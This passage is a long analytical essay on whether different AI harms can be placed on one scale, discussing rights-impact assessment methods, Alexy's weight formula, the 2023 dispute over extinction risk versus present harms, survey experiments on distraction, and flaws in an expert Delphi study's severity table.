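According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Anderson holds that if comparing the overall value of two goods serves no practical purpose, no comparison between them is true or false. Some comparisons, such as a ranking of every work of art, would be pointless. In other cases, the goods play different roles in our thinking. Someone who can save a dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ordinarily ask what they owe to each person, without measuring the two relationships against each other.

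Chang replies that people sometimes need the comparisons Anderson calls pointless, as an AI regulator with ten inspectors clearly does. Anderson's view does support leaving harms unranked when no decision depends on ranking them, as with the funder who has only six proposals to compare. The focus on what we owe each person is also close to how lawyers think about rights.

### Separate indices for separate rights

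Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies and certain companies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk AI system. Mantelero (2024) proposes a method for this assessment in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. Mantelero accepts that social scientists could combine the effects on all rights into one composite index, but rejects the idea on legal grounds. The law treats each right independently, so lesser harm to one right "cannot lead to any form of compensation" for harm to another. For example, a lender cannot justify a discriminatory credit-scoring system by showing that it protects personal data well.

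This objection doesn't depend on the small-improvement argument. Chang distinguishes values that lack a common unit from values that cannot compensate for one another. A court might be sure that an act of discrimination was worse than a data breach would have been and still refuse to let good data protection excuse the discrimination.

The assessors first ask whether the task needs AI at all. Then, for each affected right, they judge how probable the harm is and what share of the people at risk it would reach, and combine the two into a likelihood. They also judge how grave the harm would be and how hard it would be to reverse, and combine those into a severity. A grid of likelihood against severity gives the risk to that right as low, medium, high or very high. Mantelero prefers these labels to numbers because the effects are too hard to measure precisely. Nothing can measure the discrimination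 in a credit-scoring system the way a sensor measures the temperature of a room.

If the lender's system poses a very high risk of discrimination and a low risk to personal data, the assessment reports the two results separately and never averages them. The lender has to reduce the first risk and then repeat the assessment. Mantelero counts only measures that make a harm less likely, because making it milder would mean accepting some violation of the right. This departs from expected harm, which falls by half whether the harm becomes half as likely or half as severe.

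The assessors balance rights only after each right has its own result, and only when rights conflict. They then ask which interest should prevail, and a strong competing interest can make even a high risk acceptable. This differs from compensation because in a true conflict, protecting one right requires limiting the other. The lender can keep data safe without discriminating, so there is no conflict to balance.

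Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which scores government software by adding up points from six areas, is an example of what Mantelero wants to avoid. By Mantelero's count, effects on fundamental rights contribute at most 20 of the 126 points, while data management contributes 44. A system with the worst possible effects on rights and no other problems would get only about 16% of the maximum score.

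Mantelero's rule is convincing as a test of whether a system is acceptable, but it is less clear that it applies to setting priorities. A regulator with time to investigate only one of two unlawful systems has to compare them somehow, and choosing one does not excuse the other. Mantelero's own method involves some such comparison, since one proposed use of the results is to plot all the rights on one chart and decide where to intervene first. Anyone who uses the chart that way treats a very high risk to one right as more urgent than a medium risk to another.

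The method is also little help in comparing systems of different sizes. Mantelero criticises a model drawn up by the Alan Turing Institute for the Council of Europe, which grades harms by the absolute number of people affected. If a health system discriminated against all 5,000 people with a rare disease, that model would put the number affected in its lowest band. Mantelero would instead measure the share of the relevant group affected, which here is 100%. This protects small minorities, but a system that harms all 5,000 members of one group then gets the same exposure grade as one that harms all 5 million members of another.

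### Harms that resist counting

Regulators borrowed the methods of risk assessment from fields such as environmental protection, where much of the harm is countable. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the American law professor Margot Kaminski argues that these methods work best on problems that officials can quantify and work poorly on other harms, such as those to dignity and autonomy. They can also make a political choice look like a technical one. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes dignity and autonomy as impossible to quantify.

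Kaminski's worry would remain even if every harm had an exact place on some true scale of value. An agency would still find it easier to count the $40 million that businesses lost than the humiliation of 2,000 people whose benefits stopped because of their ethnicity, and it might give more weight to what it could count. A supporter of a single scale can answer that the agency should give humiliation a number too, since it may otherwise give humiliation no weight at all. But someone has to choose that number, and Kaminski's point about disguised political choices applies to that decision.

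### Alexy's weight formula

Courts regularly decide between conflicting rights, and the German legal theorist Robert Alexy has expressed their reasoning as a formula. It compares how seriously a measure would interfere with one right against how important the measure is for another:

relative weight = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

Here I₁ is the seriousness of the interference with the first right, and I₂ is the importance of satisfying the second. Alexy scores each as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). A is the abstract weight of each right, and R is the reliability of the evidence, which is 1 if the facts are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are not evidently false. The first right prevails if the result is above 1, the second prevails if it is below 1, and a result of exactly 1 is a stalemate.

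Suppose a benefits agency wants software to search claimants' bank records for fraud. The interference with privacy is serious (4) and certain (1), while the public gain is moderate (2) and only plausible (½). If the two sides have the same abstract weight, the result is (4 × 1) ÷ (2 × ½) = 4, and privacy prevails. Claudio Novelli and colleagues have applied the formula to AI to weigh the competing rights and interests that a system affects.

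Alexy's formula puts privacy and fraud prevention into the same calculation, but its numbers 1, 2 and 4 are only labels for three grades, like the incident grades from 1 to 5. Unless the evidence and the abstract weights are equal, relabelling can change which side outweighs the other here too. Suppose the interference with privacy is serious but only plausible, while the gain from catching fraud is moderate and certain. Alexy's labels give 4 × ½ against 2 × 1, which is a stalemate. If the grades were 1, 2 and 3, fraud prevention would outweigh privacy by 2 to 1.5. If they were 1, 3 and 9, privacy would outweigh fraud prevention by 4.5 to 3. The formula would supply a common unit only if a serious interference were exactly twice as bad as a moderate one, and nothing in the three grades establishes that.

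A stalemate doesn't show that the two interferences are equal either. If both are serious, making one slightly milder will usually leave it serious, so the stalemate continues, which is the pattern the small-improvement argument describes. So the formula gives a verdict in a single case, but not a rate that a regulator could use to add up harms across many cases. It does require one comparison across rights, because a judge who calls both a privacy violation and a loss to the public "serious" puts them in the same grade.

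Novelli, with Ferrigno and other colleagues, also proposes a qualitative method for the same task. Assessors describe the situations in which people will use an AI system, moving from general ones such as law enforcement to specific ones such as facial recognition. For each situation they identify the rights at stake and decide which should take priority if they conflict. New facts can overturn that priority. A police force can use the method to decide, without using numbers, whether privacy should prevail over security in a particular use of facial recognition. The method would be little help to a regulator choosing between auditing that system and preventing a $40 million outage, because the two harms arise in different systems and the rights at stake do not conflict.

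## The fear that one number would bury present harms

Kaminski worried that an agency would give too much weight to whatever it can count. Other critics fear that extinction, which nobody can count, would dominate any scale that included it, because in a sum of expected harms even a small chance of extinction can outweigh every wrongful arrest. (Some people fear the opposite, that counts of past incidents would hide catastrophe.) But the argument about extinction began as a complaint about public debate, and it needs extra steps before it becomes an objection to a scale.

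### Two open letters in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter that asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected to the letter within days.

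The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply to the letter calling for an AI pause, argues that the harms of AI are already here and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. It calls for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. It agrees with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media. But in a passage that appears in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, it complains that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered the discussion towards imaginary digital minds.

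In May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) includes Bender's reply on Twitter that people should worry about the real harms corporations are doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the Terminator films. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a similar view from an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which concluded: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

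### Limited attention and money

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema* magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how the distraction would work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a prominent topic tends to become more prominent. If preventing extinction becomes a global priority, Richards and colleagues argue, less legislation, research and funding will go to addressing biased decisions and AI's effects on workers and privacy.

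They add that rules designed for one risk can make another harder to address. A government that fears an uncontrollable AI might stop developers from releasing their models and training data to the public. But public access makes AI systems easier to inspect and makes it harder for a few companies to dominate the market.

Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike. Governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. The comparison works only if extinction by AI is also very unlikely, which Richards and colleagues believe but many researchers don't. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a well-known survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome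 such as extinction. Someone who accepts that figure won't call attention to extinction a distraction, even if it does take money from work on bias. So even people who hope to avoid comparing the two risks need some view of how large each one is before they can call a shift in attention a mistake.

### Who sets the priorities

Another complaint is about who sets the priorities. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that the pause letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

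In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) develop this into an argument about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists claim to speak for all of humanity, including people not yet born. But according to Jecker and colleagues, longtermism's best-known advocates come from the technology industry and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible on the best available evidence. They argue that neither group is diverse enough to speak for everyone. They also cite a 2019 review that found 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, none from an African or South American country.

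*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the complaint to poorer countries. It accuses wealthy parties in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and gives the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which began before large language models existed.

One answer is that extinction would kill everybody, including the people whom biased software now harms, so they have as much reason as anyone to want to prevent it. That's true, but it only helps in judging how bad extinction would be. Someone also has to decide how bad a wrongful arrest is, and a panel of people who have never been wrongly arrested may well rate it too low.

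### Who gains from talk of extinction

The critics also suspect the companies' motives. According to Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, Bender argued that warnings of doom benefit AI companies by making them look much more powerful than they are. Hoes and Gilardi cite an essay that Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote for *Scientific American* later in 2023 for the claim that stories about extinction draw attention away from demonstrated harms and suit the interests of technology companies. A company can avoid questions about the product it sells today by talking about a hypothetical future system. Jecker and colleagues say the companies have a conflict of interest because they offer ethical guidance on AI while profiting from it.

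However, some people in the industry have argued for the opposite emphasis. Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, co-wrote the *Noema* essay against making extinction a priority. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) also mentions Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that current problems deserve our full attention. The paper adds that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

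A company might prefer to talk about extinction if it expects discrimination lawsuits, or about bias if it expects a licensing law for powerful models. Both kinds of company exist, and some companies face both legal threats. So it is reasonable to keep these companies from setting the weights, but their motives are weak evidence of which risk is larger.

### How a number moves authority

These complaints apply more strongly to a scale than to an open letter, because somebody has to choose the scale's numbers. In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, the sociologists Espeland and Stevens (1998) define commensuration as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric, and they analyse it as a "mode of power". They also think that calling something incommensurable has political stakes. A campaigner who says that discrimination has no price is also saying that economists shouldn't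 decide how much it matters.

In *What's New with Numbers?*, Mennicken and Espeland (2019) describe how power shifts as people make and combine measures. Before people can measure anything, they have to negotiate what to count. They may then combine several measures into an index or a ranking. People far removed from those who made these "measures of measures" often use them, and they look precise even when they aren't.

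Suppose a ministry asks a panel to design an index of AI harm. The panel first has to decide what counts as an incident. If police arrest a man because of a faulty face match, and he spends a night in jail and loses his job, that could be one incident or three. The panel gives wrongful arrest a weight of 0.05 and catastrophe a weight of 0.4, and writes several pages about how unsure it is of both weights. Newspapers report that AI risk has risen from 61 to 64. A treasury official who has never seen the panel's reservations uses the new figure to allocate next year's budget.

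Before the index, the man could tell a parliamentary committee that the police had treated him unjustly, and the committee could act on that. Now he has to persuade the committee that 0.05 should be 0.06. The economists on the panel know how to argue about that, but he doesn't. Nobody meant to silence him, and the panel may even have included wrongful arrest in the index for his sake.

Even poor numbers can persuade people. Mennicken and Espeland give the example of Cicero, who prosecuted a Roman governor for corruption in 70 BC and urged his audience to attend to the figures, although his calculations were suspect.

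But people without power can use numbers too. ProPublica's count of errors in COMPAS gave defendants a much stronger complaint than any one of them could have made alone. The count didn't have to weigh one kind of harm against another, because it compared black and white defendants on the same kind of mistake. The man in the example could use a count of wrongful arrests in the same way. He loses influence when the panel converts arrests into points and adds them to something else.

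It is also unclear how much influence the man had before the index. Supporters of a single measure point out that officials who publish no weights still have to divide the budget, and they may hear him sympathetically without changing how they divide it. An index shifts authority from these officials, whose judgements are private, to experts who publish theirs. He is worse off only if the officials would have been easier for him to persuade.

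### Which critics object to the number

None of the leading critics of extinction talk objects to a single scale as such. The Stochastic Parrots statement and Bender's tweet are about what regulators and the public should pay attention to. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue and only deny that it should be a global priority. They also criticize calculations in which an infinite harm outweighs everything else, but their objection is that such reasoning neglects probability, which a measure of expected harm includes.

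Jecker and colleagues are even further from rejecting comparison. They criticize people for considering extinction by AI in isolation, and want to know how big risks "compare, combine and rank relative to one another", including risks unrelated to AI, such as drug-resistant infections.

The objections to the number itself came from lawyers such as Mantelero and Kaminski, whose arguments do not depend on extinction risk.

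Someone could therefore oppose talk of extinction and still favour a single scale. If the chance of extinction really is negligible, an honest scale would reflect that, and discrimination would get a definite place that it may lack in a debate full of vivid stories about killer machines. To reject the scale, this critic needs a further premise. They might argue that the people who estimate the probabilities will exaggerate them, or that extinction is so large a harm that it will dominate at any probability those people are likely to choose.

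### Experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction crowds out concern for present harms, which is partly an empirical question. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but be equally dramatic.

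Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate risks, participants who had just read about extinction should have rated those risks lower.

The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of immediate risks were as follows:

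| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

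A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will fall below 0.05 by chance.

Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, although only the first is clearly different from zero. The one negative estimate, a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate risks in the second study, narrowly misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The third study was larger and did not find this fall again. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is still possible. Five headlines probably distract people only a little, if at all.

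Hoes and Gilardi also found that participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two kinds of harm similarly. Participants probably used the upper part of the scale for anything very bad, rather than believing that biased decisions would be about as bad as the end of humanity. This is a concern for any plan to build a single scale from survey ratings.

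These results are good evidence against the claim that people can worry about only one AI risk at a time. They are much weaker evidence about money and laws. A participant could rate both kinds of risk at nine out of ten, but a regulator with ten inspectors can't send all ten to both. The experiments also measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage.

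Another difficulty is that the control group read no headlines. The comparison therefore leaves out what readers miss when a newspaper has room for one AI story and runs a piece about extinction instead of one about bias. Nobody in the experiments saw an index either, so the results can't show what happens when an official gets one total instead of several separate figures.

Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. This is a weaker claim than the article's title makes, and it leaves open whether such discussion sometimes reduces that alertness.

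### Laws and grants

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, looked at what governments and companies have done. As they reconstruct the distraction argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, shifts companies' public statements towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. If it does all this, it distracts from present harms.

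They find little support for any of these steps. Investment in generative AI did soar, but ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. Executives were influential long before people asked them about extinction risk. Companies still react to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did in February 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's Governor Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

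Some of this evidence is now out of date. A year after the veto, California enacted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses at the height of the extinction debate, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither event shows catastrophic risk crowding out present harms, though. California did not have to repeal its deepfake laws to pass SB 53, and Trump's revocation removed protections against both kinds of risk.

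Funding for work on present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the debate, and nobody knows what the foundations would have given without the debate.

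Measures of public interest also suggest that talk of extinction hasn't drawn attention away from present harms. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or rose during 2023, according to Swoboda and colleagues, and several prominent critics of extinction talk gained Twitter followers faster than before. But ChatGPT made people more curious about almost everything to do with AI, so interest in bias might have grown even faster if extinction had stayed out of the news. Environmental politics offers mixed evidence. Campaigns against habitat loss have continued alongside concern about climate change, but some conservationists complain that climate change takes most of the attention.

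Research papers offer the critics little clear evidence of rivalry between AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each one dealt with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly hostile. A paper on fairness in lending that never mentions extinction would count as disengaged, though it has no particular reason to mention it. The two fields mostly work on separate problems. They could still be competing for the same grants, which the papers wouldn't reveal.

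There is even some cooperation. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) is a letter about AI's threat to workers' rights and the risk of discrimination at work. The Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 pause letter started the quarrel, signed it. Signing a letter takes little effort, so this is better evidence of goodwill than of a change in spending.

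### Agendas with a fixed number of places

The best evidence that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out present harms comes from bodies that can only cover a few subjects. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as a climate summit spends little time on local air pollution. That is a decent reason for the summit's choice of subjects, but it still had less time to discuss discrimination as a result.

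The *International AI Safety Report*, which followed from that summit, similarly narrowed its scope in 2026, moving away from bias and privacy. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute's new remit does not quite fit the critics' story. Alongside chemical weapons and cyberattacks, ministers gave it work on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms. Security replaced discrimination in the remit, but much of the security work concerns crimes people already commit with AI. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee had earlier warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers. But the near-term security risks the committee named were cyberattacks,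 child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. Politicians can therefore focus on the present, as the critics advise, and still neglect the harms that Gebru and Bender care most about.

All three bodies had a limited number of places and someone in charge of filling them. An official who uses a single index to divide a budget is in the same position, since every pound that goes to one harm has to come from another. Crowding out is therefore a more serious worry for an index than the headline experiments suggest. A closer test would give officials a fixed budget to divide between, say, auditing hiring software and evaluating the most capable models. Half would see one combined score, and the other half would see the same information as separate scores. If the officials who saw the combined score spent much less on the audits, the critics would have evidence against the combined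 score itself.

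## How existing severity tables equate different AI harms

An official who uses one combined score relies on someone's earlier decisions about which harms are equally bad. Severity tables record those decisions. Each row is a level of severity, each column is a kind of harm, and the entries in a row are supposed to be about equally bad. The table behind the MIT-led expert survey by Saeri and colleagues has ten columns. It puts human extinction in the same row as a financial loss of $100 billion, so extinction does not dominate the table as critics of a single scale might expect.

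### How the experts made their ratings

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. This lets them learn from each other's reasons without deferring to the most famous expert. The study had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

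The survey covered the 24 risks in the subject taxonomy of *The AI Risk Repository*, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030, so 20 points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of catastrophic harm. They did this once assuming business as usual, and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

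To get one score for each risk, the researchers numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and took an average weighted by the points. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the results, gives the example of a risk with 20% of the points on level 1, 30% on level 2, 30% on level 3, 15% on level 4 and 5% on level 5:

mean severity = (20 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 15 × 4 + 5 × 5) ÷ 100 = 2.55

Five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

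| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | Same chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

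The order of these five means very little, because the mean scores of first and fifth place differ by only 0.05. A risk's mean would have risen by that much if one expert in twenty had moved all their points up a level. The chances of catastrophe differ more, although their margins of error also overlap. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online chart of the same survey, by default ranks risks by their catastrophic share. Competitive dynamics, which ties for first place by mean score, ranks fourth among these five on that measure.

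### Discrimination and privacy

Neither discrimination nor loss of privacy made the top five, so the mean severity of each is no higher than 3.44. But the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even with mitigations. That is high for present harms, and the experts' written comments help explain it.

One expert on discrimination put 70 points on level 3 ("substantial") and 30 on level 4 ("severe"). The expert reasoned that biased systems for hiring, credit and criminal justice were spreading without adequate safeguards and could shut whole groups out of jobs or housing. These points average 3.3, only slightly below the score for false information, although the expert gave catastrophe no chance.

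Another expert thought that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year, and could not keep deaths below 100 over the five years. At $20 billion a year, the five-year cost would be $100 billion, the threshold for catastrophic financial loss. One expert considered a privacy catastrophe possible but rare, because someone would have to link data from several sectors and exploit it for a long time.

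About 100 people claimed expertise in discrimination, a similar number in privacy, and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. These groups only partly overlapped, so a comparison between discrimination and cyberattacks depends on different groups of specialists reading the table in the same way.

The panel may also have been too pessimistic in all its estimates. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Most of the difference between the tournaments' estimates and the panel's may come from how they defined a catastrophe, since at least one tournament required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study required 1 million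 deaths or an equivalent harm.

### What shares a row

The full table has ten columns. Half of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most | Minor violations at most | Contained leak of basic data at most |
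| 2 Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
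| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Worldwide collapse of democracy | Total surveillance state |

Level 4 includes up to 1 million deaths, losses of $100 million to $10 billion, and "apartheid-like conditions". A faulty trading program that loses $150 million and a data breach that affects slightly more than a million people would both be at the same level as apartheid-like conditions.

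Hardly anyone believes that these harms are equally bad. Saeri and colleagues admit that the entries in a row might not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in, meaning authoritarian rule that nobody can remove, might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than with 1 million. They say they needed a common table to compare 24 risks and adapted the best they could find. They based it mainly on a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a set of severity scales by the researcher Simon Mylius.

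This is a reasonable defence of using a table, because without one each expert would have decided privately what "severe" meant, and nobody could have checked. It is a weaker defence of averaging the scores. California's SB 53 can set two thresholds without treating them as equally bad. In the Delphi study, an expert who expects apartheid and an expert who expects a $150 million loss each contribute a 4 to the mean, so the calculation treats the two harms as equal whether or not anyone believes they are.

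The columns also differ in precision. The table uses numbers for money and deaths but only adjectives for discrimination, which makes COMPAS hard to place. Its errors were arguably "systemic" (level 2), but because courts used it officially, the errors were arguably also "institutionalised" (level 3). At level 2, thousands of unjust decisions would rank below any accident that kills one person. At level 3, they would rank with an accident that kills up to 99.

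Unlike exact prices, broad levels don't require anyone to decide exactly how costly an outage must be to be worse than 2,000 wrongly stopped benefits. A $40 million outage and a $39.9 million outage both fall in level 3. But the levels still need exact cutoffs, so a loss of $99 million is level 3 and a loss of $101 million is level 4.

### The implied price of a death

Saeri and colleagues do not put a price on a death, but the table implies one if we divide the financial loss at one end of a level by the number of deaths at the same end. ("Casualties" at level 3 presumably means deaths, since level 2 already covers severe injuries.)

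top of level 3: $100 million ÷ 99 deaths ≈ $1 million per death

top of level 4: $10 billion ÷ 1 million deaths = $10,000 per death

bottom of level 5: $100 billion ÷ 1 million deaths = $100,000 per death

The implied price of a death falls by a factor of 100 between the top of level 3 and the top of level 4, then rises by a factor of 10. It falls because deaths increase 10,000-fold across level 4, from 100 to 1 million, while the corresponding financial losses increase only 100-fold. Someone designing a scale around a price per death would not choose this pattern.

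All three prices are also very low compared with the $13.7 million per death that the US Department of Transportation uses. At that figure, the losses in level 4 would correspond to about 7 to 730 deaths. The table therefore rates financial losses as far more severe, relative to deaths, than American agencies do.

Pairing low ends with low ends and high ends with high ends is only one way to read a row. If all level 4 entries count as equal, then 1 million deaths equal a loss of $100 million, or $100 per death, and 100 deaths equal a loss of $10 billion, or $100 million per death. That range is so wide that the table gives hardly any exchange rate between deaths and money.

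Level 5 has no upper limit, so a 10% chance of extinction adds exactly as much to a risk's score as a 10% chance of losing $100 billion. This may reassure people who worry that extinction would outweigh every other harm, but anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than the other harms listed has good reason to reject the score.

Other tables and questions imply very different prices per death. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of about ten, and cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Those thresholds imply a price of $200 million per death, 2,000 times the price at the bottom of level 5. The agreement between the two sets of forecasts is not very reassuring, because they are about such different events.

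### The gap between $10 billion and $100 billion

A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level in the table, because level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. In an early version level 5 started at $10 billion, but six experts who tried out the survey thought this was too low, partly because some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion and left level 4 as it was. They decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the survey more tiring.

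The change raised the implied price of a death at the bottom of level 5 from $10,000 to $100,000, although nobody had changed their mind about the value of life. As with the state laws, the designers seem to have chosen thresholds that would sort cases usefully. One participant asked which level to choose for a loss that fell in the gap between levels. Experts who rounded up would have scored the same forecast differently from those who rounded down.

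Even the higher threshold, $100 billion, is easy to reach over five years. According to comments on fraud and on cyberattacks, each already causes losses of more than $20 billion a year, which would make both risks catastrophic by 2030 if nothing changed. The table labels a loss of $100 billion "economic collapse", but that is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output.

The participant who asked about the gap also described a case in which AI puts 1 million software engineers, each earning $100,000 a year, out of work for a year. Together they would lose $100 billion. The table rates that loss as a catastrophe, on the same level as more than 1 million deaths, so it equates a year of unemployment for one engineer with one death. The participant pointed out that this could happen in a future where most people are flourishing.

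The table also has no instruction on whether to subtract benefits. Another expert asked whether the survey meant the total harm from AI or the difference from a world without it, and gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die. But the alternative may be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance wouldn't cover, so some would have missed out anyway. Counting every death could put the formula in level 4 within five years, while counting only the deaths that wouldn't have happened without it might put it lower.

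All this affects the study's most prominent result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, adds that most established frameworks for managing risk would call such a chance intolerable. The study supports this with two sets of guidelines from American agencies that manage dams, where the main concern is loss of life. A 10% chance of a million deaths would be intolerable by that standard, but the guidelines were not meant for judging a 10% chance that scammers take $100 billion over five years. Telling these two forecasts apart would require knowing which column the experts had in mind, and the survey did not include that question.

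### Counting only the worst kind of harm

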